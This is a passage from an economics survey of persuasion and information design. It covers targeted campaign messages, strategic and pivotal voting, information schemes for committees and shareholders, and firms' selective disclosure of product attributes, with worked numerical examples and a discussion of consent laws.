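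- **Neither side can decide it alone, but the two together can.** A public campaign never wins, and a targeted one sometimes does.
- **Nobody can win without status quo voters.** The challenger loses with either kind of campaign.

In an electorate that is 40% left, 20% status quo and 40% right, voting by simple majority, the median voter's ideal is the status quo. According to median voter theorems, such a status quo beats any alternative, certain or uncertain, as long as voters share the same information. Targeted messages give voters different information, so the theorems no longer apply. If the left's ideal is −0.2 and the right's is 0.4, the challenger wins 30% of the time, with 80% of the vote. If the split were 20%, 60% and 20%, he would have no chance.

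Voters on the same side need not have identical ideals. Titova shows that if a message persuades a moderate left voter, the challenger can widen it to include policies that more extreme left voters like, and it will persuade them too. The same holds on the right. The challenger can therefore design his campaign around the most moderate voter he needs on each side.

### Why he does not need commitment

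Titova's challenger chooses his messages after learning his policy, so he would abandon any plan that stopped suiting him. He follows the plan because he never has a better option.

If his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, he already wins. If it is 0.5, he would like to tell left voters "between −0.4 and 0.2", but the model does not allow false messages. He could send a different true message, such as "between −0.4 and 0.5". Left voters do not expect that message, and in Titova's equilibrium they respond by assuming that he has a policy they would reject. (An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.) He loses whatever he tells them, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

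Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, work out when true but vague messages can replace commitment in general. They study one receiver with a limited number of actions and a sender who wants the same thing in every state. The sender can do as well as he would with commitment if, and only if, some optimal committed scheme meets two conditions:

- In each state, the receiver takes one definite action, with no randomness.
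- In no state does the sender do worse than he would by revealing that state.

The prosecutor fails the first condition because his scheme convicts a randomly chosen 3/7 of innocent defendants, and he would not keep to that fraction without commitment.

A continuous range of states solves this problem, because the sender can choose which bad cases to mix with the good ones instead of picking them at random. If innocent defendants differed in some provable detail, such as the exact time of an alibi, the prosecutor could group the guilty with the 3/7 of innocent defendants whose detail fell in a certain range. He could not truthfully send that message about the other innocent defendants. Titova and Zhang prove that with two actions and a continuous range of states, each with zero probability by itself, there is always an equilibrium that gives the sender the same result as commitment. With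 many separate states, each unlikely, he comes close to that result. With three or more actions, the second condition can fail.

In *Discussion*, a set of slides commenting on Titova's work, Zeng (2024) reduces the election to two possible policies, −1 and 1, with one voter at each end and both votes needed. Each voter must be at least 75% sure that the policy is hers. With commitment, the challenger tells each voter "yes" whenever the policy is hers and a third of the time when it is not, and he wins with probability 1/3. Truthful messages alone would not achieve this, because a challenger with policy −1 would send the voter at 1 the vague message "−1 or 1" every time, not just a third of the time. She would then think the policy at most 50% likely to be hers and reject him. In Titova's model, where policies lie on a continuous line, the policy's exact position replaces the randomization.

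The challenger's strategy works only if his messages are verifiable. Cheap talk would be as useless to him as it is to the prosecutor, and Titova concludes that even targeted cheap talk cannot swing an election that he could not win with public messages. He benefits from a rule against false statements because it makes his misleading true ones believable. The model therefore fits voting records, documents and checkable commitments much better than slogans. Promises about the future fit only if something prevents the candidate from breaking them.

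### What if voters assume the worst?

The 30% figure is the challenger's best case. Truthful messages can also lead to full disclosure through a process that economists call *unravelling*. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods does so, because otherwise buyers would assume they were average. The average among those who stay silent then falls, so the next best seller discloses too, and so on until buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has the worst goods.

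Titova and Zhang point out that this chain depends on buyers rewarding each small improvement, for instance by buying a little more. A vote is all or nothing, so a candidate who already has a voter's support gains nothing by separating himself from slightly worse candidates, and the chain may not start.

If each voter assumes that a vague message hides a policy she would reject, vagueness persuades no one, and the challenger can do no better than reveal his position. In the example with ideals of −0.2 and 0.4, he then always loses. His chance of winning in the model can therefore be anything from 0% to 30%, depending on how voters read vague messages, and Titova presents 30% as an upper bound.

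Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, ask which of these readings is plausible. In one of their examples, a centrist incumbent knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. The voter gets 1 from choosing the right challenger, 0 from choosing the wrong one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If the incumbent stays silent and she infers nothing from his silence, she keeps him. He would reveal what he knows only if she took silence as at least 90% likely to mean that one particular challenger was better. Gieczewski and Titova reject that reading as arbitrary, because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better. In a second example they also reject the sender's favourite outcome, because senders with good news could credibly distinguish themselves. Their analysis has a single receiver, so it does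 not show what happens when a candidate must persuade two groups at once.

The 30% result also depends on what losing candidates say. A challenger at 0.5 cannot win, because left voters will reject him. The scheme works only if he tells right voters "between −0.4 and 0.8", though he could win the same right-wing votes by revealing 0.5. He has no reason to prefer either message. If all such candidates revealed their exact positions, right voters would realise that the vague message came only from candidates with policies between −0.4 and 0.2, and they would reject it.

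Laboratory evidence suggests that people are less sceptical than full unravelling requires. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose either one or two attributes. With two, they disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of whatever they left out, but receivers did not become more suspicious. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose which true evidence to show from a larger pool, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. Outside the laboratory, the political scientist Roni Lehrer finds that voters expect clear positions from parties but often vote for vague parties, according to the University of Mannheim's *How Much Ambiguity Can Democracy Handle?*. These findings make the sceptical outcome look less likely,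 but none of the studies tested what happens when opposed groups receive different messages.

### What if the opponent answers?

In Titova's model, only the challenger can target voters. An incumbent who can only make public statements about the status quo does not stop the challenger, provided the challenger has time to respond. If both candidates can target voters, Titova expects the truth to come out, and she cites two earlier models that support this under certain conditions.

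In *Mystifying but Not Misleading* (Janssen and Teteryatnikova, 2016), two parties know each other's positions and make public statements that can be vague but must be true. When each party can describe its opponent's position as well as its own, voters choose as if they were fully informed. The parties compete for shares of the same vote, so any vagueness that distorts the result hurts one of them, and that party can reveal both positions. When each party can describe only its own position, outcomes range from full disclosure to none. Voters may take a party's unexpected disclosure as a sign that its rival is closer to the centre, which discourages both parties from disclosing.

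*Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2012) does allow targeting, and reaches almost the opposite of Titova's conclusion. In its model, voters may be unaware of some issues, but rival candidates raise every issue with the voters who care about it, and the election turns out as if everyone were fully informed. This result can fail without competition, without targeting, or when voters are poor at working out why a candidate sent a particular message, though in the last case attacks on the opponent can restore it. An earlier working version of the paper adds that competition is unnecessary if voters know the issues and are unsure only about positions. Titova's voters are in that situation, yet her challenger can mislead them. The results differ largely because of how voters read vague messages. Schipper and Woo's voters reason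 sceptically about a candidate's motives, while Titova selects the equilibrium that suits the challenger best.

Competition protects voters less when candidates cannot prove their whole platform. In *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure* (2019), two candidates choose their policies as well as their messages. Each can promise a project to one interest group at everyone else's expense, or promise no project. Some voters see the full platforms. The others learn only one true fact about each candidate, who chooses which fact to tell each group.

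Suppose there are ten groups, and a project is worth three times as much to its own group as it costs each of the other nine. The project is wasteful, since it brings a benefit of 3 at a cost of 9. The paper's formulas then give these results:

- If fewer than 25% of voters see full platforms, both candidates always promise a wasteful project.
- If between 25% and 40% do, both good and bad outcomes are possible.
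- If more than 40% do, neither candidate promises one.

With a single public message, candidates choose the efficient platform as long as some voters are fully informed. With targeting, a candidate can tell the favoured group about its project and tell the others something harmless. An honest candidate can't prove that he has made no such promises, because showing a voter that he hasn't promised one project doesn't rule out another. If candidates can expose each other's promises, the efficient outcome becomes possible whatever the share of informed voters, but the inefficient one remains possible too.

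### What if voters compare messages, or think about the result?

Targeting also requires keeping each group's messages from the other. If left and right voters saw both sets of messages, they would share one belief and could not both back the challenger. Titova therefore recommends publishing all campaign advertisements.

The model's voters are also *expressive*, which means that they get their payoff from supporting the better candidate, whether or not their vote affects the result. That is reasonable in a large electorate, where one vote almost never matters. If voters cared only about the result and the challenger needed both groups, a right voter's choice would matter only when left voters also backed him. That happens only when his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2. Such a policy is bad for the right voter on average, so she would reject him. Left and right voters' choices would matter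 in exactly the same cases, so both groups would base their votes on the same belief, and the challenger's chance of winning would fall to zero.

In the 2024 version, targeting works only if voters do not reason in this way. The 2025 version allows voters to care about the result, as long as they also care at least a little about whom they support. If this second, expressive motive is weak, the challenger still has some chance of winning, but a smaller one than if it is strong. Under Titova's conditions, with ideals of −0.2 and 0.4, he wins about 25% of the time if voters give the two motives equal weight, and about 16% if the expressive motive gets only a tenth of the weight.

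## Does private persuasion survive voters who think strategically or have their own information?

The private voting schemes described earlier assume sincere voters, who consider only their own message. A *strategic voter* also considers that her vote changes the result only if it is *pivotal*, meaning that the other votes leave the outcome open. She therefore assumes that her vote is pivotal, infers what that implies about the proposal, and votes accordingly.

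A careful bidder at an auction reasons similarly. She wins only if everyone else bids less, which suggests she has overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. According to *Aggregating information by voting*, it inspired the name of the swing voter's curse, in which a voter's ballot decides the result only in cases where she should vote against the option she favours.

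### Why the three-voter scheme fails

In the three-voter example, a proposal needs two votes to pass. The sender tells all three voters "yes" when the proposal is good and often tells a random pair "yes" when it is bad. Sincere voters then pass 75% of proposals.

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) shows that strategic voters would not follow these messages. Take a voter who hears "yes" and expects the other two to follow their messages. If the proposal is good, the others both heard "yes" too, and it passes whatever she does. If it is bad, only one of the others heard "yes", and it passes only with her support. Her vote matters only when the proposal is bad, so she should vote no. If she gets 1 when the group decides correctly and 0 otherwise, her expected payoff is 1/2 from voting yes and 1 from voting no.

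It is also an equilibrium for all three strategic voters to always vote yes, because none of them can then change the result alone. The sender likes this equilibrium best, but Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, set it aside as unappealing because voters ignore their messages. They ask instead how often the sender can win when sincere voting must be an equilibrium.

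### Persuading one voter more than necessary

The sender's best solution is to mislead *k* + 1 voters when he needs only *k*. A bad proposal then passes even if one persuaded voter changes her mind, and a good one still gets everyone's vote. Nobody is ever pivotal, so nobody gains by ignoring the advice. With *n* voters and any rule short of unanimity, his chance of winning is *p*(*n* + *k* + 1)/(*k* + 1), capped at 1. With a prior of 0.3 and simple majority, the formulas give:

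| Voters | Votes needed | Private, sincere voters | Private, strategic voters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 80% | 67.5% | 60% |
| 9 | 5 | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 51 | 89.4% | 88.3% | 60% |

With three voters, misleading one more than a majority means misleading everyone, so the private scheme becomes a public message and loses its advantage. With 101 voters, the sender misleads 52 people at a time instead of 51, which lowers his chance of winning by about one percentage point.

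The sender could instead make voters pivotal for good proposals as well as bad ones. Kerman and colleagues try this with five voters and a prior of 1/3. The sender tells exactly three voters "yes" whenever the proposal is good and half of the time when it is bad. He wins 2/3 of the time, no more than with a public message. He would win 3/4 of the time by misleading four voters at a time.

The repair is fragile, because a voter who is never pivotal has no reason to follow the advice either. If voters sometimes made mistakes, the curse would return. With 101 voters, a persuaded voter would cast the deciding vote on a bad proposal after one mistake by another persuaded voter, but on a good one only after fifty mistakes. A small expressive motive, like the one in Titova's model, would instead strengthen the repair.

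### Making voters pivotal when the proposal is good

Pivotal reasoning can also help the sender. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, describe a scheme based on an idea they credit to Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, and to Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*. Adapted to the three voters above, it works like this:

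- In 99% of cases, the sender tells all three "yes", whether the proposal is good or bad.
- In the other 1%, he tells two random voters "yes" and the third "no" if the proposal is good. If it is bad, he tells two random voters "no" and the third "yes".

A voter who hears "yes" can change the outcome only if the proposal is good, and a voter who hears "no" can change it only if the proposal is bad, so both have a definite reason to obey. The sender passes every good proposal and 99% of the bad ones, or 99.3% overall. A voter who hears "yes" still thinks the proposal has only about a 30% chance of being good, but she supports it because her vote makes no difference if it is bad.

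Sincere voters would reject every proposal under this scheme because no message brings them close to their threshold of 1/2. So the sender has to know how voters reason as well as what they want.

Oddly, the scheme also makes unanimous support a worse sign about the proposal than a narrow majority. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, exclude such schemes by requiring that an extra "yes" never make the messages as a whole less favourable to the proposal. They find that private messages still beat public ones when strategic voters have different thresholds.

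Suppose the three voters have thresholds of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and two votes are enough. For every 80 proposals, the sender could use these messages:

| Proposals | Who hears "yes" |
|---|---|
| 15 good | first and second voters |
| 9 good | second and third voters |
| 12 bad | first and second voters |
| 3 bad | first and third voters |
| 41 bad | nobody |

The first voter hears "yes" for 15 good and 15 bad proposals, the second for 24 good and 12 bad, and the third for 9 good and 3 bad. In each case, the share of good proposals just reaches the voter's threshold. Exactly two voters hear "yes" whenever anyone does, so a persuaded voter is always pivotal, and she learns nothing new by taking this into account. The scheme passes 39 proposals, compared with 36 for the best public message, which is aimed at the second voter.

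The sender gains from private messages because any public message strong enough to convince the second voter convinces the first more than necessary. Private messages let the sender give the first voter weaker evidence and win the third voter's support for a few more bad proposals. This works only if voters cannot tell which of them are paired. If the first voter knew she was paired with the third, she would know that the proposal was bad.

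In *Pivotal persuasion*, voters differ in how much they personally lose by voting yes. Chan and colleagues find that those who lose less are more likely to vote for the proposal when it is the wrong choice, and that private messages again raise the sender's chance of winning. But he cannot win every time unless at least one voter would approve the proposal without persuasion if the decision were hers alone.

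### Vetoes and unequal votes

Under unanimity, the simple scheme still works when voters reason about being pivotal. Everyone hears "yes" together under that scheme, so a voter who hears "yes" already knows their vote is pivotal.

Bardhi and Guo study a sender who needs unanimous approval for a proposal that may be good for some voters and bad for others, though their interests are correlated. If the evidence shown to each voter can depend on what is true for all of them, the sender leaves the most demanding voters indifferent, while the more lenient ones gain. If it can depend only on what is true for that voter, some voters learn everything, some learn a little, and some approve without learning anything. The most demanding voters get high-quality information. A lenient voter can reasonably approve without any, because her vote matters only if the better-informed voters also approve.

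Votes can also carry different weights, as they do among shareholders. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, describe a chief executive who wants shareholders to approve an acquisition that is profitable with probability 1/3. Each shareholder has a threshold of 1/2. One holds three votes and four hold one each, so approval takes four of the seven votes.

Each shareholder will follow a yes recommendation as long as she gets it at most half of the time when the acquisition is unprofitable. When it is unprofitable, the chief executive persuades the large shareholder and one small one with probability 1/2, and all four small ones with probability 3/8. If shareholders vote sincerely, the acquisition passes 11/12 of the time overall. This falls to 8/9 if one small shareholder sells her shares to another, and to 2/3 if she sells them to the large one, who then has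 a majority alone. With a public message, the acquisition also passes 2/3 of the time.

Kerman and Tenev prove that for sincere voters, a public message is optimal exactly when someone has a veto. In the United Nations Security Council, private lobbying would therefore add nothing on substantive votes, where permanent members have vetoes, but could help on procedural ones. With strategic voters, a public message is sometimes best even without a veto, and the sender again does better by persuading slightly larger coalitions than he needs.

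### Why independent messages can hurt the sender

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, seems to contradict these results. In Wang's model, a sender facing strategic voters never does better with private messages than with public ones, and can do worse. The results differ because Wang assumes that the sender draws each voter's private message independently from the same rule, and so cannot choose which voters hear "yes" together. *Discriminatory Persuasion*, which Wang co-wrote, confirms that this assumption makes public persuasion optimal.

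If each of the three identical voters independently hears "yes" about every good proposal and some bad ones, the messages can split only when the proposal is bad. A voter who hears "yes" is pivotal only if the other two messages are split, which would mean the proposal is bad, so she votes no. To make a split weaker evidence of a bad proposal, the sender must sometimes tell voters "no" about good proposals, which loses him votes. If all three voters follow their messages, he wins at most about 40% of the time. He can get back to 60% if one voter always votes no and the other two must both vote yes, but the public message does equally well.

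Voters can do better with private messages than with public ones in Wang's model, because each voter considers the case where their own vote decides the outcome and takes account of what the others have probably heard in that case. Whether they do better depends on how their thresholds compare.

### Elections where voters have their own information

So far, only the sender has provided information. In a large election, many voters already know a little, and together they may know a great deal. This is the idea behind the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which in its classical version assumes that voters share the same interests and vote sincerely on independent information. If each of 101 such voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

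Heese and Lauermann start from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's modern version of the Condorcet jury theorem, which covers strategic voters with different thresholds and allows for partisans who always vote the same way. In a large electorate, the election outcome is almost certain to be the one the majority would choose if everyone knew the state.

A public message does not change this, because it only replaces the voters' shared prior with another one, and the theorem holds for any prior that leaves some doubt. Independent private messages make no difference either, because they add to the independent information that voters already have. The sender needs correlated private messages to change the result.

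With such messages he can, in principle, get any result. Heese and Lauermann prove that for whatever outcome he wants in each state, there is a scheme with an equilibrium in which that outcome becomes almost certain as the electorate grows. He can even have good proposals rejected and bad ones passed. For this reversal, he mixes two kinds of information:

- **High quality, almost always.** Every voter learns the truth from a message that reads "good" or "bad".
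- **Low quality, very rarely.** Almost everyone gets a blank message, which says nothing about the proposal. Each voter also has a tiny chance of getting the opposite of the truth instead.

Voters know these odds but not which kind of information has gone out. Suppose that most of those who read "good" vote no, and most of those who read "bad" vote yes. The following steps show why they would keep doing so:

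1. When the information is of high quality, everyone has the same message, so the wrong side wins by a wide margin.
2. When it is of low quality, almost everyone relies on what they already know. The right side wins, as the jury theorem predicts, but by a smaller margin because voters' own information is mixed.
3. A tie is therefore far more likely when the information is of low quality.
4. A voter who reads "good" reasons that if her vote decides the result, the information is probably of low quality. Her message must then be one of the rare false ones, so the proposal is bad and she votes no. A voter who reads "bad" votes yes for the same reason.

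Since the information is nearly always of high quality, the wrong side nearly always wins, even though almost every voter has learned the truth.

An example with 2,001 voters shows how strong step 4 can be. With that many voters, Heese and Lauermann's scheme gives low-quality information one time in a thousand, and each voter's chance of a false message in that case is one in a million. The odds that a "good" message is true are therefore around a billion to one, before the voter considers that her vote matters only if the others tie. But if the vote would split 60–40 with low-quality information and 80–20 with high-quality information, a tie among the other 2,000 voters is about 10¹⁷⁶ times as likely with low-quality information, which far outweighs the billion-to-one odds.

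The rule that posteriors must average to the prior does not prevent this. The rule constrains a voter's average belief across all cases, while a strategic voter acts only on what she would believe if her vote were pivotal. That case is so rare in a large election that the rule hardly limits what she would believe if it occurred.

To use this scheme, the sender does not have to know the voters' prior, thresholds or private information, or the exact share of votes required. He also needs almost no commitment. Given how voters respond, he already wants to send the high-quality messages, so he only has to be bound often enough to make the rare low-quality ones credible.

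The scheme can also work in small groups. Heese and Lauermann give an example with 11 voters, a prior of 1/3 and private information that is right two thirds of the time. In this example, a version of the scheme designed to pass every proposal succeeds at least 93% of the time. If groups of voters disagree about which state is good, the scheme still works, provided the election is closer when voters have only their own information than when they know the state. It is an open question whether another scheme could work without this condition.

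### Do real voters reason this way?

Because of what a tie would imply, the 2,001 voters would have to disregard a message that is almost certainly true. If the expected split is 60–40, the chance of an exact tie is less than one in a billion billion. McMurray (2017), in *Voting as communicating mandates*, writes that much of the literature treats attention to such rare events as an important mark of a rational voter. It is hard to believe that voters in mass elections think this way. Kerman and Tenev list many laboratory experiments and several studies of real elections in which people voted sincerely.

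Strategic reasoning is more plausible in boards and committees, where one vote often matters. Heese and Lauermann cite evidence that shareholders vote strategically. But members of a small committee can also talk to each other, which the model leaves out.

The method can work even when some voters are sincere rather than strategic. In another of Heese and Lauermann's examples, 40% of 199 voters are sincere, and the sender still gets the outcome he wants more than 99% of the time. His usual message in this version is the same in both states, so sincere voters learn almost nothing from it. The reversal scheme would backfire if every voter were sincere, because they would believe the true messages and nearly always choose correctly.

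Even if all voters are strategic, the theorem guarantees the sender's outcome only in *some* equilibrium. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same reversal messages have another equilibrium in which the right side almost always wins. They give two reasons why voters might settle on the manipulated equilibrium. First, voters who read "good" or "bad" only have to treat the message as false, whereas in the other equilibrium the right response depends on the whole electorate's preferences. Second, a strategic voter who expects everyone else to be sincere would also do best to vote against her message. Neither reason shows that a real electorate would settle on the manipulated equilibrium, and Heese and Lauermann offer no experiment in which one did.

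## What does tailored disclosure do to consumers, and do rival senders protect them?

A shopper, unlike a voter, gets what she chooses whatever other people do, so she has no reason to think about pivotal votes. But she should think about why a firm showed her one fact about a product and not another. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study a firm that knows what each consumer cares about and picks a true fact to suit her. In their example, ski resorts on Facebook advertise family activities to married users with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger users.

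Unlike the prosecutor in the earlier sections, the firm does not commit to a rule in advance. It also has to show one fact in full, so it cannot be vague as Titova's challenger can.

### Two attributes, one advertisement

In the model, a product has two attributes, and its value to a consumer is the sum of what each attribute is worth to her. An advertisement can describe only one attribute, and the consumer learns from it exactly what that attribute is worth to her. In the examples below, each attribute is independently worth anything from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely.

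A firm without data about a consumer's preferences shows her an attribute at random, so it can use the same advertisement for everyone. If it knows her preferences, it shows the attribute she values more, which requires different advertisements for different people. The lack of space also stops the unravelling described earlier, because every advertisement leaves out an attribute and a consumer therefore cannot infer from the omission that the missing one is bad.

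Suppose the firm shows a consumer her better attribute, which is worth 0.6 to her.

- A *wary* consumer knows that the firm chose it for her. The other attribute must be worth between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 on average, so she values the product at 0.9.
- An *unwary* consumer thinks the firm chose at random. She expects the other attribute to be worth 0.5, so she values the product at 1.1.

If the better attribute is worth *d*, the wary consumer values the product at 1.5*d*, which is right on average, while the unwary consumer values it at *d* + 0.5. Suppose *d* is 0.6 and the price is 1. The wary consumer values the product at 0.9 and does not buy. The unwary consumer values it at 1.1, buys it, and loses 0.1 on average.

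The results below apply these formulas to a single firm with a fixed price. The consumer's gain is the product's true value minus the price, averaged over all cases, including those in which she does not buy.

| | Sales at price 0.6 | Consumer's gain | Sales at price 1 | Consumer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attribute | 90% | 0.405 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Best attribute, wary consumer | 84% | 0.432 | 56% | 0.148 |
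| Best attribute, unwary consumer | 99% | 0.405 | 75% | 0.125 |

The wary consumer gains from the firm's selection at both prices. She learns more from seeing her better attribute than from seeing a random one, because a low value for the better one means both are poor.

The unwary consumer buys some products that she should reject. But she also buys some good products that she would have rejected if she had seen only their worse attribute, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that if attribute values follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, she gains from selective disclosure when the price is above the product's average value and loses when it is below.

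The result for wary consumers is also conditional. It holds for many standard distributions, including the uniform, normal and exponential, but can fail when very bad attributes are too common. Suppose one attribute in ten is a disaster and the others are all equally good. Showing a random attribute reveals a disaster 10% of the time, while showing the better of two reveals one only when both are disasters, or 1% of the time. Even a wary consumer may therefore prefer to see a random attribute.

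### Why a firm may regret having the data

At a price of 0.6, the firm would like to promise to show a random attribute, because it would then sell 90% of the time. But if consumers believed the promise, the firm could secretly use their data to choose the attribute and sell 99% of the time. Wary consumers foresee this and are less persuaded by what they see, so the firm ends up selling only 84% of the time. At a price of 1, the firm has the same incentive to use the data secretly, but it ends up better off, selling 56% of the time instead of 50%. In this example, when consumers are wary, using their data to choose the attribute helps the firm when the price is above 0.75.

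Hoffmann and colleagues show that every firm collects the data and discloses selectively if it cannot commit not to. Wary consumers benefit from this inability to commit.

### Rival firms with fixed prices

With several firms, a wary consumer gains whenever one of them switches to showing her its best attribute, whatever the others do. If two equally good firms charge the same price and she buys from one of them, the average value of her purchase rises from 1.17 to 1.20 when both switch.

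Competition also makes firms more willing to use data openly. A consumer with good alternatives will choose a product only if it looks excellent, and selective disclosure makes very high valuations more likely. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that equal firms that can commit all choose selective disclosure when the number of competitors is above a threshold, and that this is not an equilibrium below it. In the uniform example, two firms are enough. Each wins half of the customers, and a firm that promised to show a random attribute instead would win only 48%.

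Unwary consumers do as well as wary ones when equal firms compete. If one firm shows an attribute worth 0.8 and the other shows one worth 0.6, a wary consumer values the products at 1.2 and 0.9, and an unwary consumer values them at 1.3 and 1.1. Both consumers choose the first product, so competition corrects the unwary consumer's choice even though she still overvalues both products.

This protection disappears if only one firm targets her. If that firm shows her an attribute worth 0.75 and a rival shows her a random attribute worth 0.7, she values the products at 1.25 and 1.2. She picks the first, although it is worth only 1.125 on average. Equal competition also doesn't protect her when she decides whether to buy anything, because she compares inflated values with a fixed alternative.

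Hoffmann and colleagues extend the result to elections with two equal candidates, where selective disclosure by both helps each voter back the candidate who suits her better. The gain is small because her choice matters only when her vote is pivotal. This conclusion is much more favorable to targeting than Titova's because the voters' tastes are independent, so one voter liking a policy doesn't make it bad for another. In Titova's model, left and right voters want opposite things, and only one candidate targets them.

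### Personalised prices

The results change when firms also use the data to set a price for each consumer. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that firms know how much each consumer values each product. The firm selling her favourite then charges the difference between her valuations of that product and her second choice. If production costs nothing, a wary consumer gains the value of her second choice.

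Every firm now prefers selective disclosure, whether or not consumers expect it and no matter how many rivals the firm has. Whether consumers benefit depends on the number of rivals. The table shows a consumer's average gain in the uniform example when the firms are equal and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Firms | Random attribute | Best attribute, wary consumer | Best attribute, unwary consumer |
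|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

A single firm charges each consumer the full amount she thinks the product is worth, so a wary consumer gains nothing under either kind of disclosure. An unwary consumer who sees an attribute worth 0.6 pays 1.1 for a product worth 0.9, and would be better off staying out of the market.

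With two firms, selective disclosure makes the products seem more different from each other, so the winning firm can charge more. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that wary consumers always lose in this case, because the higher prices outweigh the benefit of choosing better products. With more firms, a consumer's favourite product usually has a close rival, which holds its price down. The paper proves that wary consumers gain once there are enough equal competitors, and three are enough in the uniform example.

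Unwary consumers do better than wary ones when equal firms compete. With attributes worth 0.8 and 0.6, a wary consumer sees a difference of 0.3 between the products and pays 0.3, while an unwary consumer sees a difference of 0.2 and pays 0.2 for the same product. A campaign that only taught consumers to be wary would help the firms in this case.

### When does a consent law help?

A law that requires consent makes data collection visible. A firm that does not ask for data can then convince consumers that it is not selecting facts for them, which it could not do before.

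With fixed prices and wary consumers, the law can harm consumers if competition is weak. At a price of 0.6, the single firm in the first example would stop asking for data, even though the consumer would have agreed. Its sales would rise from 84% to 90%, and her average gain would fall from 0.432 to 0.405. At a price of 1, the firm would ask and she would agree, so the law would change nothing, but a ban on data collection would still harm her.

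If consumers are unwary and equal firms compete at fixed prices, the consent law does not backfire in this way, because firms do not want to restrain themselves. But it does not help consumers either, since competition already leads them to the right choice. Restricting data can help unwary consumers who face one firm, or firms that differ in quality or in their ability to target.

Personalised prices strengthen the case for regulation. Firms then always want the data, so none uses the consent law to commit to not collecting it. A wary consumer facing two equal firms can protect herself by refusing consent. An unwary consumer facing a single firm needs protection more, but the law protects her only if the consent request makes her understand how the firm will use her data. For equal firms with personalised prices, Hoffmann and colleagues find that banning data collection helps consumers if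 and only if there is too little competition.

These results count only the effects of data on product information and prices. They place no value on privacy for its own sake.

The disclosure options consumers are given can also affect how they fare. In *Platform-enabled information disclosure*, Gambato and Peitz (2025) study an online marketplace where sellers personalise prices and consumers decide what to reveal within limits set by the platform. The platform may allow no disclosure, offer a choice between revealing everything and nothing, or let consumers reveal only part, as when someone deletes an airline's cookies but keeps the rest. Consumers often benefit from partial disclosure because they can use it to get lower prices. The platform earns its money from sellers, so it tends to prefer less disclosure unless better terms for consumers would attract enough of them. Competition between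 sellers can make the platform more restrictive, so competition is not always a substitute for a rule that gives consumers control.

### Does the sender need to know the person, or only to reach her privately?

Firms in these models already know the consumer's preferences. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a sender who has to ask for them. Each receiver has a private threshold, *r*, and decides whether to act. Acting gives her ω − *r*, where ω is the unknown quality of the product, and not acting gives her 0. The sender commits either to one public signal or to a scheme in which it asks for her threshold and sends a message that depends on her answer. The sender cares about how often she acts and may also care about her payoff.

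Their equivalence theorem shows that the sender gains nothing by asking. The two buyers from earlier, with thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, illustrate why. For every hundred products, the sender sold them 100 units with private messages and 80 with the best public signal.

Now suppose the seller cannot tell the buyers apart. The first buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. If she answers honestly, she buys 30 good products and 30 bad ones, so her gains and losses cancel. If she pretends to be the warier buyer, she gets 30 good products and only 10 bad ones, for a net gain of 20. Both buyers therefore claim to be wary and buy 40 units each, so the seller again sells 80 in total.

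The general argument has four steps:

1. For any given answer, a receiver's expected payoff falls in a straight line as her threshold rises. She picks the best answer, so the graph of her payoff against her threshold follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines and is convex.
2. This curve cannot fall below what she would get with no information or rise above what she would get with full information.
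3. The slope of the curve at each threshold determines how often a receiver with that threshold acts.
4. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that some public signal produces any curve that meets these conditions. That signal therefore leads to the same payoffs and the same frequency of action as asking.

A seller can sell much more often if he knows each buyer's threshold. Suppose quality and thresholds are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who knows the buyer's threshold can sell 75% of the time by telling her only whether quality is above a cutoff chosen for her, but one who doesn't know it sells 50% of the time, whatever he discloses and even if he asks her for it. An AI shopping assistant that had to rely on a buyer's own account of her limits would be in the same position as the seller who doesn't know her threshold.

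In Kolotilin's model, a buyer is worse off when the seller knows her threshold, because the seller then gives her just enough information to make her buy, and she gains nothing from it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a wary consumer facing fixed prices usually benefits from being known, because the firm has less control over information. It can only choose which of two facts to reveal, whereas Kolotilin's seller can set the odds of a misleading recommendation at exactly the highest level the buyer will accept.

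The equivalence theorem applies only when the sender persuades receivers one by one. Under its conditions, it suggests that tailoring works because the sender knows the person, and that a separate channel adds nothing by itself. In the three-voter example, private channels helped the sender even though all the voters had the same known threshold, because the sender could choose which voters heard "yes" together.

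A separate channel can also help when people care about different things, as in an example from an earlier draft of the paper (Kolotilin, Li and colleagues, 2015). A product has two features, each present with probability 1/2, independently of the other. There are three equally common types of people. The first type acts only if she is sure the first feature is present, and the second only if she is sure the second feature is present. The third acts unless she thinks it more than 75% likely that both are present.

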